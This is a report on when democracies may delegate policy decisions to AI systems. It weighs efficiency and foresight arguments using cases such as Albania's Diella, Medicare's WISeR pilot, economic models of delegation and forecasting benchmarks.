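# When a democracy may delegate policy decisions to AI: efficiency, foresight and popular sovereignty

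## What it means to delegate a policy decision to an AI system

Delegating a policy decision to an AI system means giving software the power to decide a question of public policy, such as the level of a tax or the age at which a state pension begins, within limits that a public body sets and can change. Democracies already delegate many such questions to unelected officials. Central banks set interest rates, and regulators cap water companies' prices. In the 2020s, governments have begun to let AI systems advise on public decisions, draft them and occasionally make them, usually for one of two reasons. The efficiency argument is that the system costs less, works faster or treats like cases alike. The foresight argument is that it anticipates consequences that ministers and voters miss, or keeps to a long-term plan that the next election would disrupt. Whether either argument justifies delegation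 depends on what a government delegates and on what terms, and public debate is often careless about both.

### From advice to unreviewed decision

A finance ministry that must set next year's fuel duty can ask an AI system for advice. The system then forecasts revenue and traffic at several rates, and the minister picks one. The ministry can instead have the system draft the order, including the rate, for the minister to amend, sign or reject. It can let the system decide subject to a veto, so that the new rate takes effect on a fixed date unless the minister stops it. Or it can let the system decide without review, so that the rate takes effect and no official checks it or can block it.

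These arrangements differ in what happens when no official acts. If the system only advises or drafts, last year's rate stands, but if officials have only a veto, the new rate comes into force. This small procedural change has a large effect, because a minister who is busy, unsure or inattentive now lets through a choice that the same minister would previously have held up.

Drafting is closer to deciding than it may appear. A draft order already contains a rate, a set of exemptions and specific wording, and a reader who has only an afternoon to review it is more likely to correct what is there than to notice what is missing. The order still has no force until someone signs it.

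Writers on automation more often use three labels from the debate about armed drones. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* applies them to government. With a human "in the loop", a weapon fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and fires on its own while a person watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody oversees it or can override it. Advice and drafting by an AI system therefore keep a human in the loop, a decision that a person can veto puts the human on the loop, and a decision that nobody reviews leaves the human out of the loop.

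People, including Danaher, use the labels loosely. His example of a tax system with a human on the loop automatically issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, and officials then choose whether to carry them out. By the stay-at-home test, a summons that binds the taxpayer as soon as the system issues it is a decision, while a recommendation that has no effect until an official acts on it is only advice.

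*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) classifies the same arrangements by how much of the thinking people do. A state governs "through" algorithms when software carries out defined tasks under close supervision, as in routine tax processing. It governs "with" them when, for example, human planners use a model's results in their own deliberations, and "by" them when software holds much of the power to decide, as when it allocates police patrols. These categories capture how much software influences a decision, which the loop labels miss. But the "by" category includes both software that acts alone and software whose recommendations a person reviews, so it obscures who can stop a decision, which is what matters most for a democracy.

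Danaher points out that a human who is formally in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess the result, because some systems rely on factors too complex for a person to follow. A minister who signs whatever such a system recommends has a veto only on paper. Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of rule in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in public decisions. The term does not imply that machines have seized power. An office full of conscientious officials can be an algocracy if the software determines what they see and what they can sensibly question.

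### Applying a rule and making one

This report is about making policy rather than applying it. A parliament that sets the pension age at 67 instead of 66 is making policy, and a pensions office that works out whether a woman born in March 1961 may claim this year is applying it. Much of the automation now in government applies rules, including the automated welfare systems whose failures have done most to damage automation's reputation.

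The two differ in how a mistake can be shown. If the office gets the woman's entitlement wrong, a tribunal can compare the decision with the statute and correct it. A parliament choosing between 66 and 67 has no statute to check its answer against, because it is deciding what the statute will say. The usual evidence in favour of an automated system is its error rate, which can be measured only where there is an agreed right answer.

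The line between making a policy and applying it is not always clear. A rule that pays for treatment when it is "medically necessary" leaves much open, so whoever applies the rule in a million cases in effect decides how generous it is.

### Lending power and giving it away

In this report, delegation means giving another the power to decide within limits while keeping the right to set those limits and take the power back. A parliament delegates when it lets a central bank set interest rates under a statute that parliament can amend. Alienation means giving power away for good, so that the giver lacks either the right or the means to recover it. The difference is like that between leasing a house and selling it. A state that keeps full legal power to overrule its software still comes close to alienating the power to decide if it has let go of everyone who knew how to do the work without the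 software.

The one who delegates is the principal, and the one who decides on the principal's behalf is the agent. A common problem is that their interests differ. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale when the family selling the flat wants a good price. The agent's mandate is its stated goal, powers and limits. Modern government is a chain of such relations, from voters to parliament to minister to agency. Delegating to an AI system adds a link at the end of the chain, and usually also involves the company that built the model, which has its own interests.

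Popular sovereignty is the principle that final political authority in a state belongs to its people. They exercise it most visibly when they adopt or amend a constitution by referendum. Political thinkers have long distinguished the sovereign from the government, which is the set of bodies that rule from day to day on the sovereign's behalf. When an election removes a government, the people remain sovereign.

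In this report, "sovereignty" means the people's rule over their own government. The word also commonly means a state's independence from foreign powers, and discussions of "AI sovereignty" mostly concern chips, data centres and suppliers. That independence is relevant here where it affects the people's rule. If a foreign company can withdraw or alter the model that sets a country's carbon price, its voters have less control over the price than their constitution entitles them to.

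Legitimacy is what makes it rightful for a body to rule and enforce its decisions. A junta may lack legitimacy even if it collects taxes as competently as the elected cabinet it overthrew. Authority is the power to give people a duty to obey, or at least a reason to obey that does not depend on their agreeing with the order. For example, a motorist has to keep to the speed limit even if he thinks it is absurdly low. A doctor's warning about smoking creates no such duty. The patient has a reason to stop because smoking is harmful, and ignoring the warning is foolish but not disobedient.

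### Real uses in late 2026

The most famous case is Diella, which began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's portal for public services. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) recounts that in September 2025, after a presidential decree authorised Prime Minister Edi Rama to create a virtual ministry, he put the chatbot in his cabinet and assigned it public procurement, the buying of goods and works by the state. He promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible".

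Diella, Albania's virtual minister, does far less than its title implies. In February, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert told her there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. Seven months later, the head of Albania's procurement agency described the project as still in development, with its technical specifications barely finished, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

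Rama then announced a second system, Gjoni, which will work on a range of procurement processes. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) dates the announcement to 17 November 2026. Rama said losing bidders will be able to check every page of a process by hand (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and that Diella will hold a virtual file on each business. All of this is advice and drafting, and nothing on the public record shows Diella awarding a contract. Most of it is still to come. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement as autumn of next year.

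It is unclear who would sign if it did. El País reported that the government has never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told the German broadcaster DW that a minister under the constitution is a physical person who answers to citizens, and on that reading no one holds the office.

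An AI minister has no private interests, but the people who build and run it may. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Albania's AI minister, Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the investigation continues and that Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question. Even so, whoever configures a system that screens bids is as much an agent of the public as any minister, and is less visible. The chain of delegation also includes two American companies, Microsoft and OpenAI, which supply the underlying technology.

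The United States has delegated more in practice, with far less ceremony. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, traditionally paid for most treatment without requiring prior approval. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Six private companies use AI to check requests for selected treatments, including knee arthroscopy and skin substitutes, against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software does not make the final decision to refuse payment, and a licensed clinician must support every recommendation to refuse, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

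A human therefore has to sign off on refusals, at least formally, but may not review approvals. Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, maintains that it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter hostile to the pilot, quotes this claim with some scorn. If the company is right, the programme occupies two places on the scale, because the system approves care without review but a human must sign each refusal. The stricter check on refusals is sensible, since a wrongful refusal hurts the patient more than a wrongful approval hurts the treasury.

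The payment terms work against this. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) explains that CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from denied claims, though it also penalises them for inappropriate decisions and high rates of appeal. This is the same problem as the estate agent's. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* also doubt that overworked clinicians will often overrule the software.

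WISeR is designed to apply coverage rules rather than make them, but its effects are harder to classify. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. The lead researcher warned that nobody yet knows whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the new requirement to ask permission, which might have deterred doctors and patients even with human reviewers. Still, older people in the six states are receiving noticeably less of the targeted care, although the coverage rules have not changed.

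People made that choice, however. CMS picked the treatments, wrote the contracts and set the incentives. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) call the software's role ministerial, because the same tools could as easily serve the opposite policy, such as approving necessary treatment in the shortest possible time. Elected representatives have also continued to oversee the programme. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar federal money for it (National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026), though it was still running in November.

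The use of language models to write law and regulation is more widespread and harder to see. Schneier and Sanders describe a law written entirely by AI, which a Brazilian legislature passed in 2023, and a model that the French government built to help its parliament handle amendments. By the end of 2024, a fifth of legislative staff in the American states reported using AI, and another two fifths were considering it. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, approved a plan to use AI in drafting and revising the country's laws. Press reports in January 2026 described a plan at the US Department of Transportation to draft regulations with a commercial language model. In each of these cases, a person or an assembly still enacts what the software writes. An American regulation, for example, normally goes out for public comment and then to an official for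 signature, regardless of how it was drafted.

### Three cases

None of these governments has let an AI system make a policy on its own, or even subject to a veto. Three simple hypothetical bills before the parliament of an ordinary democracy can help us examine that step.

One bill concerns a reservoir above a town, which stores water for homes and farms but must also have room to catch a flood. The AI system would set the releases through the dam, hour by hour, between a minimum and a maximum level that the statute fixes. Another bill concerns a carbon price, which emitters pay on each tonne of carbon dioxide. The system would adjust the price every quarter to meet an emissions target that Parliament has already legislated. The last bill would let the system set the state pension age for each generation of workers as life expectancy and the public finances change.

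| | How settled the goal is | How measurable success is | How far the decision divides gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir releases | Almost everyone wants a dry town and running taps | High: levels and flood damage are visible within hours or months | Little on most days, sharply in an extreme flood or drought |
| Carbon price | Settled in law, still disputed in politics | Moderate: emissions figures arrive yearly, but the price's share in any change takes longer to work out | Considerably: drivers, heavy industry and homes with gas heating pay most |
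| Pension age | Unsettled: sound finances, fairness between generations and a decent retirement compete | Low: the fund's balance is measurable, the rightness of the age is not | Almost entirely: each added year moves money and free time from some groups to others |

Running the reservoir is an engineering job on most days, but the system must also choose how much space to keep empty in case of a flood when that space could hold water in case of a drought. Farmers and householders could reasonably disagree about that choice, so even the reservoir bill delegates some policy. The pension bill has a technical side too. An actuary can calculate how much a higher pension age would save, regardless of anyone's politics, but that calculation can't settle whether a bricklayer with a bad back should work another year so that the fund balances.

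Under each bill, parliament can choose any arrangement from advice to unreviewed decision, but the time available limits the choice. In a storm, the engineer on duty may have twenty minutes to overrule a release. A minister would have weeks to veto a carbon price. Pension ages change so slowly that parliament could vote on every change without the delay doing any harm. Of these three decisions, the one that leaves the least time for review also has the least disputed goal, but urgent decisions can also be divisive. An order to close schools in an epidemic may have to come within days, and it divides people as deeply as any pension reform.

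## The efficiency argument for delegation

The simplest reason to let an AI system decide is that it would do the job better than the people who do it now. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A public body has a given goal, such as keeping a town dry and its taps running.
2. An AI system reaches that goal at lower cost, or with fewer errors, than the elected or appointed people who would otherwise decide.
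3. Letting the system decide sacrifices nothing else of weight.
4. Therefore the system should decide.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, so the dispute is about the premises.

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defends a closely related argument. He argues that once a society has settled its fundamental values, it ought to carry out the policies that serve them best, and that AI is better than people at finding those policies in some areas of science, engineering and economics. To set aside doubts about the engineering, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes goals and constraints from people and returns policies. The box clearly outperforms human experts in rigorous tests, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra concludes that a society could use such a box if people kept control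 of its goals and had a backup.

His version has no equivalent of premise 3. He considers what a society might lose only later, in objections about participation, legitimacy, morality, transparency and accountability, most of which would apply even if the box never made a mistake. The thought experiment also assumes that the box works, which is what a real parliament would most need to find out.

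Premise 2 compares the system with "the people who would otherwise decide", but those people can use AI too. A carbon-pricing system may do better than a minister working alone but no better than a minister who has its forecasts. In that case the country can get the same benefit by taking the system's advice, without delegating. The argument for delegation works only if the system does better without the minister's final word than with it. This does happen. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon 2025), a literature review, describes research by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on teams of people and machines that perform worse than either would alone. Officials slow the software down or add their own bias to its results. Many approve whatever it proposes and in time lose the skill to check it.

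### Four kinds of efficiency

People who call a system efficient may mean that it is accurate, cheap, consistent or fast. A system can have one of these qualities without the others, and each supports the argument for delegation in a different way.

Accuracy is the most direct support for premise 2, but it also depends on premise 1, because an error is a failure to reach some goal. The engineers at the reservoir can check a forecast of tomorrow's inflow against the inflow they measure tomorrow. Nobody can check a choice of pension age in this way until someone has said what the pension age is meant to achieve.

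Low cost also supports premise 2, but it matters much less in making policy than in applying it. An agency that processes ten million claims a year saves a great deal if each one costs a few pence instead of a few pounds. But a parliament sets the pension age only once in a decade or so, and the salaries of the people who work out what it should be are trivial compared with the pensions. A slightly worse decision would cost many times more than the amount saved on salaries.

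Consistency means treating like cases alike. It supports premise 2 where differences between officials are a source of error, as when two clerks give the same claimant different answers. It also bears on premise 3, because people value equal treatment for its own sake and would gain some of it. The drawback is that a consistent but faulty system makes the same error everywhere, whereas the errors of ten careless officials differ and partly cancel out.

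Speed supports premise 2 only when delay does harm. In a storm, an hour's delay at the dam can flood a street. But the carbon price changes once a quarter and could wait another week, and there is no benefit in computing a pension age in seconds when it is announced years ahead. Speed can also weaken premise 3, because nobody has time to object to a decision that takes effect immediately.

### When a bureaucrat should decide

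Economists have long studied a human version of this question, asking which tasks a society should leave to elected politicians and which to unelected officials. The best-known model is from Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007). In it, politicians and bureaucrats differ only in what they want, and neither is assumed to be cleverer or more public-spirited. The politician wants to win the next election, while the bureaucrat, meaning a top official such as a central bank governor, wants to look able because a reputation for ability brings better jobs and professional esteem.

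The result of a policy, *y*, is the sum of ability, effort and noise:

*y* = θ + *a* + ε

Here θ is the policymaker's ability, *a* is effort, and ε is luck or anything else outside the policymaker's control. The public sees *y* but cannot tell how much of it came from each source. Both θ and ε follow normal (bell-curve) distributions. Policymakers choose how hard to work before they know their ability at the task, and each extra unit of effort burdens them more than the last.

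When observers see a good result, they attribute only part of it to the bureaucrat's ability, because the rest may be luck. That part is β, the variance of ability divided by the combined variance of ability and luck. An extra unit of effort therefore raises the bureaucrat's apparent ability by β, and he works until the burden of another unit would outweigh that gain. Observers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge his ability, but he still makes it because doing less than they expect would make him look less able than he is.

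To win re-election, the politician must produce a result, *y*, better than voters would expect from an average replacement. Extra effort makes this more likely, and the size of the effect is the height of the bell curve for ability and noise combined, measured at its middle. When ability varies widely, the curve is wide and low, so the election depends mostly on things the politician can't influence and effort changes the odds less.

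Suppose effort costs *a*²/2, so that each further unit costs *a*, and let the variance of the noise be 1. Effort then comes out as follows:

| Standard deviation of ability | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 | 1 / √(2π × 1.25) = 0.36 |
| 2 | 4 / 5 = 0.80 | 1 / √(2π × 5) = 0.18 |

The politician works nearly twice as hard as the bureaucrat on a task that almost anyone can do, but the bureaucrat works more than four times as hard as the politician on a task where ability varies a lot. They work equally hard when the standard deviation of ability is about 0.7. Since average ability is the same in both jobs, citizens do better with whoever works harder. Neither reaches an effort of 1, the best level for citizens. The exact figures depend on Alesina and Tabellini's simplifying choice to set both the value of holding office and the market value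 of ability to 1. A politician who valued office more would work harder than the table shows, but would still work less as the spread of ability grew.

The bureaucrat and the politician both make less effort when a policy's results are noisy and so hard to read, as with a pension reform. If the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 4 while the standard deviation of ability stays at 2, the bureaucrat's effort falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and the politician's from 0.18 to 0.14.

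The model fits much of what governments do. They tend to leave interest rates, utility regulation and public debt management to specialists, and some people are much better at all of these jobs than others.

Alesina and Tabellini also consider policies that divide gains and losses. They imagine three voters sharing a cake. A politician needs two votes, so he gives half the cake to each of two voters and none to the third. He can then work less and bake a smaller cake, because the third voter's share makes up the difference for the other two. A bureaucrat whose reputation depends on the size of the cake keeps working, but has no particular reason to divide it fairly. Voters who don't yet know which of the three they will be should prefer the bureaucrat if they can tell him to cut equal slices and trust him to do it. If he would divide the cake arbitrarily, cautious voters may prefer the politician,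 because he has to give some to a majority.

Some evidence suggests that such instructions can work. India's independent Finance Commission shares revenue among the states by set criteria such as poverty. A second body, made up of politicians and members of government, did a similar job. Research by Stuti Khemani, which Alesina and Tabellini cite, found that the independent commission's transfers matched the stated aims of fairness more closely than the second body's did.

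### Changing minds, losers and lobbies

Policymakers usually have several tasks, and how they divide their effort matters as much as how hard they work. In the second part of their study, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008), Alesina and Tabellini conclude that politicians are preferable when the public's preferences are uncertain or when losers need compensation. Bureaucrats are preferable when vested interests have a lot at stake or when governments face time inconsistency, the temptation to abandon a policy that was best when they announced it. Alesina and Tabellini set out the full reasoning in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2004), the working paper behind both articles.

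Delegating to a bureaucrat is harder when the public's preferences are uncertain, because somebody has to write his instructions in advance. Suppose the public will probably want a policymaker to work on one task, but may turn out to want another. A bureaucrat instructed to work on the likelier task devotes all his effort to it, even if the public changes its mind. A politician follows the public to win votes. Alesina and Tabellini cite American foreign policy before and after 11 September 2001 as an example of how quickly preferences can change. As a remedy, they suggest letting elected politicians choose and revise the goal while the bureaucrat chooses the means. The British government does this when it sets an inflation target and leaves interest rates to the Bank of England.

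In Alesina and Tabellini's model, politicians are better than bureaucrats at compensating people who lose from a policy. A new motorway, for example, may benefit a whole region but ruin the people whose houses stand beside it. A politician who needs votes from both groups transfers money from the winners to the losers. A bureaucrat told to maximise the total benefit directs his effort better than the politician does, but he pays the householders nothing. Alesina and Tabellini doubt that anyone could write a better instruction, because "social welfare" is too vague for outsiders to judge an official by.

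Lobbies can bribe both politicians and bureaucrats, but only politicians can legally accept money for an election campaign. Bureaucrats are therefore harder for lobbies to capture, but only in countries where the courts punish bribery. That advantage is one reason to have independent regulators for electricity and water companies.

### A delegate with no career and no election

The bureaucrat's effort of 0.80 comes entirely from his ambition. Hard tasks suit him because they give him the most opportunity to prove his ability. An AI system is not seeking a better job or a second term, so the result in the table does not carry over to it.

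A supporter of delegation may regard this as an improvement, since a system that doesn't tire or shirk needs no incentive to work. Alesina and Tabellini's model gives that view some support. In it, if society could write a perfect performance contract, paying exactly for results, delegating to a bureaucrat would always be better than leaving the task to a politician. They set this possibility aside because public policy has many goals, and most are hard to measure and harder to put in a contract. Software that pursues a written objective comes closer to the perfect contract than any official has, but it removes only the problem of laziness, not the difficulty of writing down the goals. That difficulty may even grow, because a system that follows badly written instructions to the letter won't depart from them when they are absurd, as an official can.

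Uncertainty about ability drives a bureaucrat to work harder, but with an AI system it is only a risk. Testing can reduce that risk. Engineers can test a reservoir system on fifty years of recorded storms before it operates any gates, but no one can test a new central bank governor this way. The test is informative as long as future storms resemble the recorded ones.

The findings about changing preferences and compensation apply to AI almost unchanged, because they depend on the instructions and hardly at all on whether a person or a machine receives them. Suppose a gas crisis doubles heating bills and voters decide they would rather meet the emissions target five years late. A carbon-pricing system instructed to meet the target on time will keep raising the price until somebody changes its instructions. Parliament could give software far more detailed instructions than any human official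 could follow, with different rules for hundreds of circumstances, but these would help only in crises the drafters had foreseen. Parliament could also tell the system to compensate poorer households, but it would first have to decide who counts as poor and how much they should get.

Lobbies cannot bribe software or contribute to its campaign, but the people who build and adjust it can be bribed or can profit from its decisions. Albanian prosecutors have accused officials of the agency behind Diella of rigging tenders, and the companies in the Medicare pilot keep a share of the savings from refused care. A supplier that wants its contract renewed is in much the same position as Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat, because it needs to look competent by whatever measure the contract specifies. This incentive is useful if the measure is flood damage, but if it is money saved on treatment, the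 supplier looks competent when patients go without care.

Politicians' own motives also still matter when the delegate is an AI. In the working paper, Alesina and Tabellini show that politicians like to delegate tasks that may go wrong, so that someone else takes the blame, and to keep tasks that let them reward supporters. Setting the pension age is both kinds of task. A government that wants to raise the age without losing an election may find it convenient to blame the system, so a minister's enthusiasm for delegating is poor evidence that delegation is efficient.

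### How good the decisions are

The most influential test of premise 2 is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. They studied bail in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers used roughly 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 to train a program to predict that risk from information the judge also had, such as the charge and the defendant's previous record.

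Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him, so the researchers tested the program by comparing judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The program started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and chose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the strict judges. It chose better than the strict judges had. In the researchers' simulation of the whole city, the program could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

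These are large gains, and Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites the study as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. He adds that engineers can often correct a known fault in an algorithm, which may not be possible with a person, though he also lists research on algorithms that reproduce bias. However, the gains were simulated, and no judge used the program. Some judges may also have cared about things the program ignored, such as whether a defendant would lose his job if jailed, and would then look inaccurate by a standard they weren't using. Kleinberg and his colleagues tested for several such motives.

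Bail was close to an ideal case for the efficiency argument because the law fixed the goal, the outcome was known within months, and there were hundreds of thousands of past decisions to learn from. Policy decisions seldom meet these conditions, and much of the recent evidence comes from cases that don't. The drop in treatment in Medicare's pilot states, for instance, shows how much less care the programme paid for, but it would measure efficiency only if someone knew how much of the missing care was useless.

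Some analysts now survey language models in place of the public. A ministry could try out a pension reform on simulated voters in an afternoon. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how closely such simulations match real respondents. When a question about values is reworded without changing its meaning, people give the same answer about 85 per cent of the time. Eight of the nine models gave the same answer every time, and the ninth, Scout, did so about 90 per cent of the time. That consistency would be a virtue in an official who decides claims, because a claimant's choice of words shouldn't affect the outcome. But a ministry that relied on simulated voters would think public opinion on its reform was firmer than it is.

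Not all the models were consistent in every respect. In an American election survey, reversing the order of the answers to a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one answer by about 4.4 percentage points. The change was 0.3 points for an OpenAI model and 10.6 for a model from the French company Mistral. A government that wants consistency has to test the specific model it plans to use.

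### Right once and right every time

Most tests of AI measure whether a system can do a task, but a government also needs to know whether it will do the task every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4 per cent. Weaker models did far worse. For one, the share of families it could solve at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently.

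AI of the same generation has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, so the exam failures do not indicate general weakness. Kelly and colleagues made the exam hard on purpose, basing every family of questions on one that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in the spring of 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant improvement over the previous six months. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved pictures, and more reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

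Even a small error rate produces many errors when a system decides often. A controller that sets the reservoir's releases every hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. An error rate of 3 per cent would mean about 260 bad settings, and a rate of one in a thousand about nine. On most days a bad setting does no harm because the next hour's setting corrects it, but in a flood it could be a disaster. A real controller would probably be a specialised program, which the exam doesn't measure. The exam's results matter more for a general-purpose model that reads a river gauge through a camera or summarises engineers' reports. They also show why a high average score is not enough to justify removing the engineer who can overrule the system in a storm.

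Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see another gap, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and count it as a transformative technology. But when they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The experiment was about AI research, so it isn't direct evidence about tax or pensions. The result is still worrying for anyone who wants an AI to design policy, because that also means deciding which questions matter and what would count as a good answer. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models, and the result may not last.

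Even if it doesn't, premise 2 will remain hard to verify. A system might one day choose better pension ages than any parliament, but there would be no agreed test to show it. Governments would have to trust that the system was better, or infer it from the system's success at other things.

The political scientists König and Wenzelburger, whose work Rymon reports, name two conditions for automated decisions to work well. The goals must be stable and unambiguous, with clear measures of success, and the decisions must recur often enough for a system to learn from them. Managing the reservoir meets both conditions on an ordinary day. The carbon price has a legislated target, but setting it quarterly gives a system only forty decisions to learn from in a decade, each made under different economic conditions. The pension age is decided only about once a decade. Premise 2 could therefore readily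 be established for the reservoir and is plausible for the carbon price, but nobody yet has grounds to assert it for the pension age.

### Efficient at what?

The strongest objection to the efficiency argument would hold even for Sætra's infallible box. Efficiency is a relation between means and an end, so it can't determine which end to pursue. For example, a city can make its traffic lights efficient at moving cars or at protecting pedestrians, but it has to choose between those aims on other grounds. Sætra accepts that people can call a policy the best only after they have settled the criteria, which he leaves to politics. But he also describes most political problems as complicated optimisation problems, and König and Wenzelburger disagree. As Rymon presents their view, a business can convert its trade-offs into money, while a government considering predictive policing has to weigh less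 crime against less liberty without a common unit. Disputes over abortion or same-sex marriage are even further from optimisation, since the two sides want different things.

Defenders of delegation can reply, with good reason, that much of government isn't like abortion. Nobody wants floods, late ambulances or power cuts. Parliaments settle many other goals by law and then need someone to carry them out. Often a government can also improve matters without ranking its goals, because current policy does badly on all of them. Sætra gives the example of the AI Economist, a system that designed tax policies for a simulated economy and both raised productivity and reduced inequality. Someone who cares only about growth and someone who cares only about equality could both vote for that. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which the people involved in a food donation service helped design the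 algorithm that allocated its deliveries. The service became more efficient, and participants thought its results were fairer.

Such improvements eventually run out. Once no change to the tax system can increase growth or equality without reducing the other, someone has to tell the software how much growth a given gain in equality is worth. Similarly, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay at traffic lights are worth accepting to prevent one injury. If politicians don't decide, an engineer will, perhaps without noticing, when choosing a technical setting.

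The reply mostly succeeds in the reservoir case. The town agrees on what it wants, except for how much space to keep empty for a flood. Parliament can set that amount for each season and leave the hourly releases to the system. That task has a clear goal, provides frequent feedback and requires speed.

The carbon price is harder to delegate, even though Parliament has already legislated the target. A system could look for the series of prices that meets the target at the lowest total cost, and might well do it better than a minister worried about the next by-election. But the lowest total cost can still fall heavily on some people, as with the householders beside the motorway. Here they are the people who heat with gas and drive long distances to work. The efficiency argument supports letting the system set the price if Parliament decides separately how to compensate those who lose most,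 and remains free to change the target when voters change their minds.

To delegate the choice of pension age, a parliament would first have to write the goal. It might say that people should spend a third of their adult lives in retirement and that contributions must cover the cost. If it could agree on this, and on what to do when the two requirements conflict, an actuary could calculate the pension age in a spreadsheet from figures for life expectancy and wages. If it instead told the AI system to choose an age that is fair and affordable, the system would have plenty to decide, but efficiency would be no reason to prefer its answer, because people disagree about what is fair.

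## The foresight argument for delegation

Two arguments for delegation appeal to foresight. The prediction argument is that an AI system predicts the effects of a policy more accurately than voters and ministers do. The commitment argument is that elected governments often know which policy would be best over thirty years but abandon it anyway, so a delegate that never faces an election should keep to it. Advocates easily shift between the two. A speech may open with a minister who failed to foresee a crisis and close with one who foresaw it and did nothing, though these failures need different remedies.

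The prediction argument requires an AI that forecasts well, but it gives little reason to let the AI decide, because a minister can read a forecast and act on it. The commitment argument does give a reason to take the decision away from ministers, but it doesn't require a clever delegate. A fixed rule, or an official on a long contract who resists pressure, might work as well as an AI.

### How well AI forecasts events

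Most of the evidence on prediction comes from contests between AI systems and superforecasters, people who have repeatedly forecast world events far better than others. The best known is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Software generates half of the questions from data series such as share prices, interest rates and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. One question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

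The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast of something that happens scores 0.04, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

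By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams forecast better than individuals. The firm also suspects some AI systems of copying the current market price, which was supplied with the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entrants with the price they saw and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's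 system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest. Most of the apparent skill of ForecastBench's own basic models came from the people whose bets set the price. On a 100-point index, where answering 50 per cent to every question scores 50, these models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

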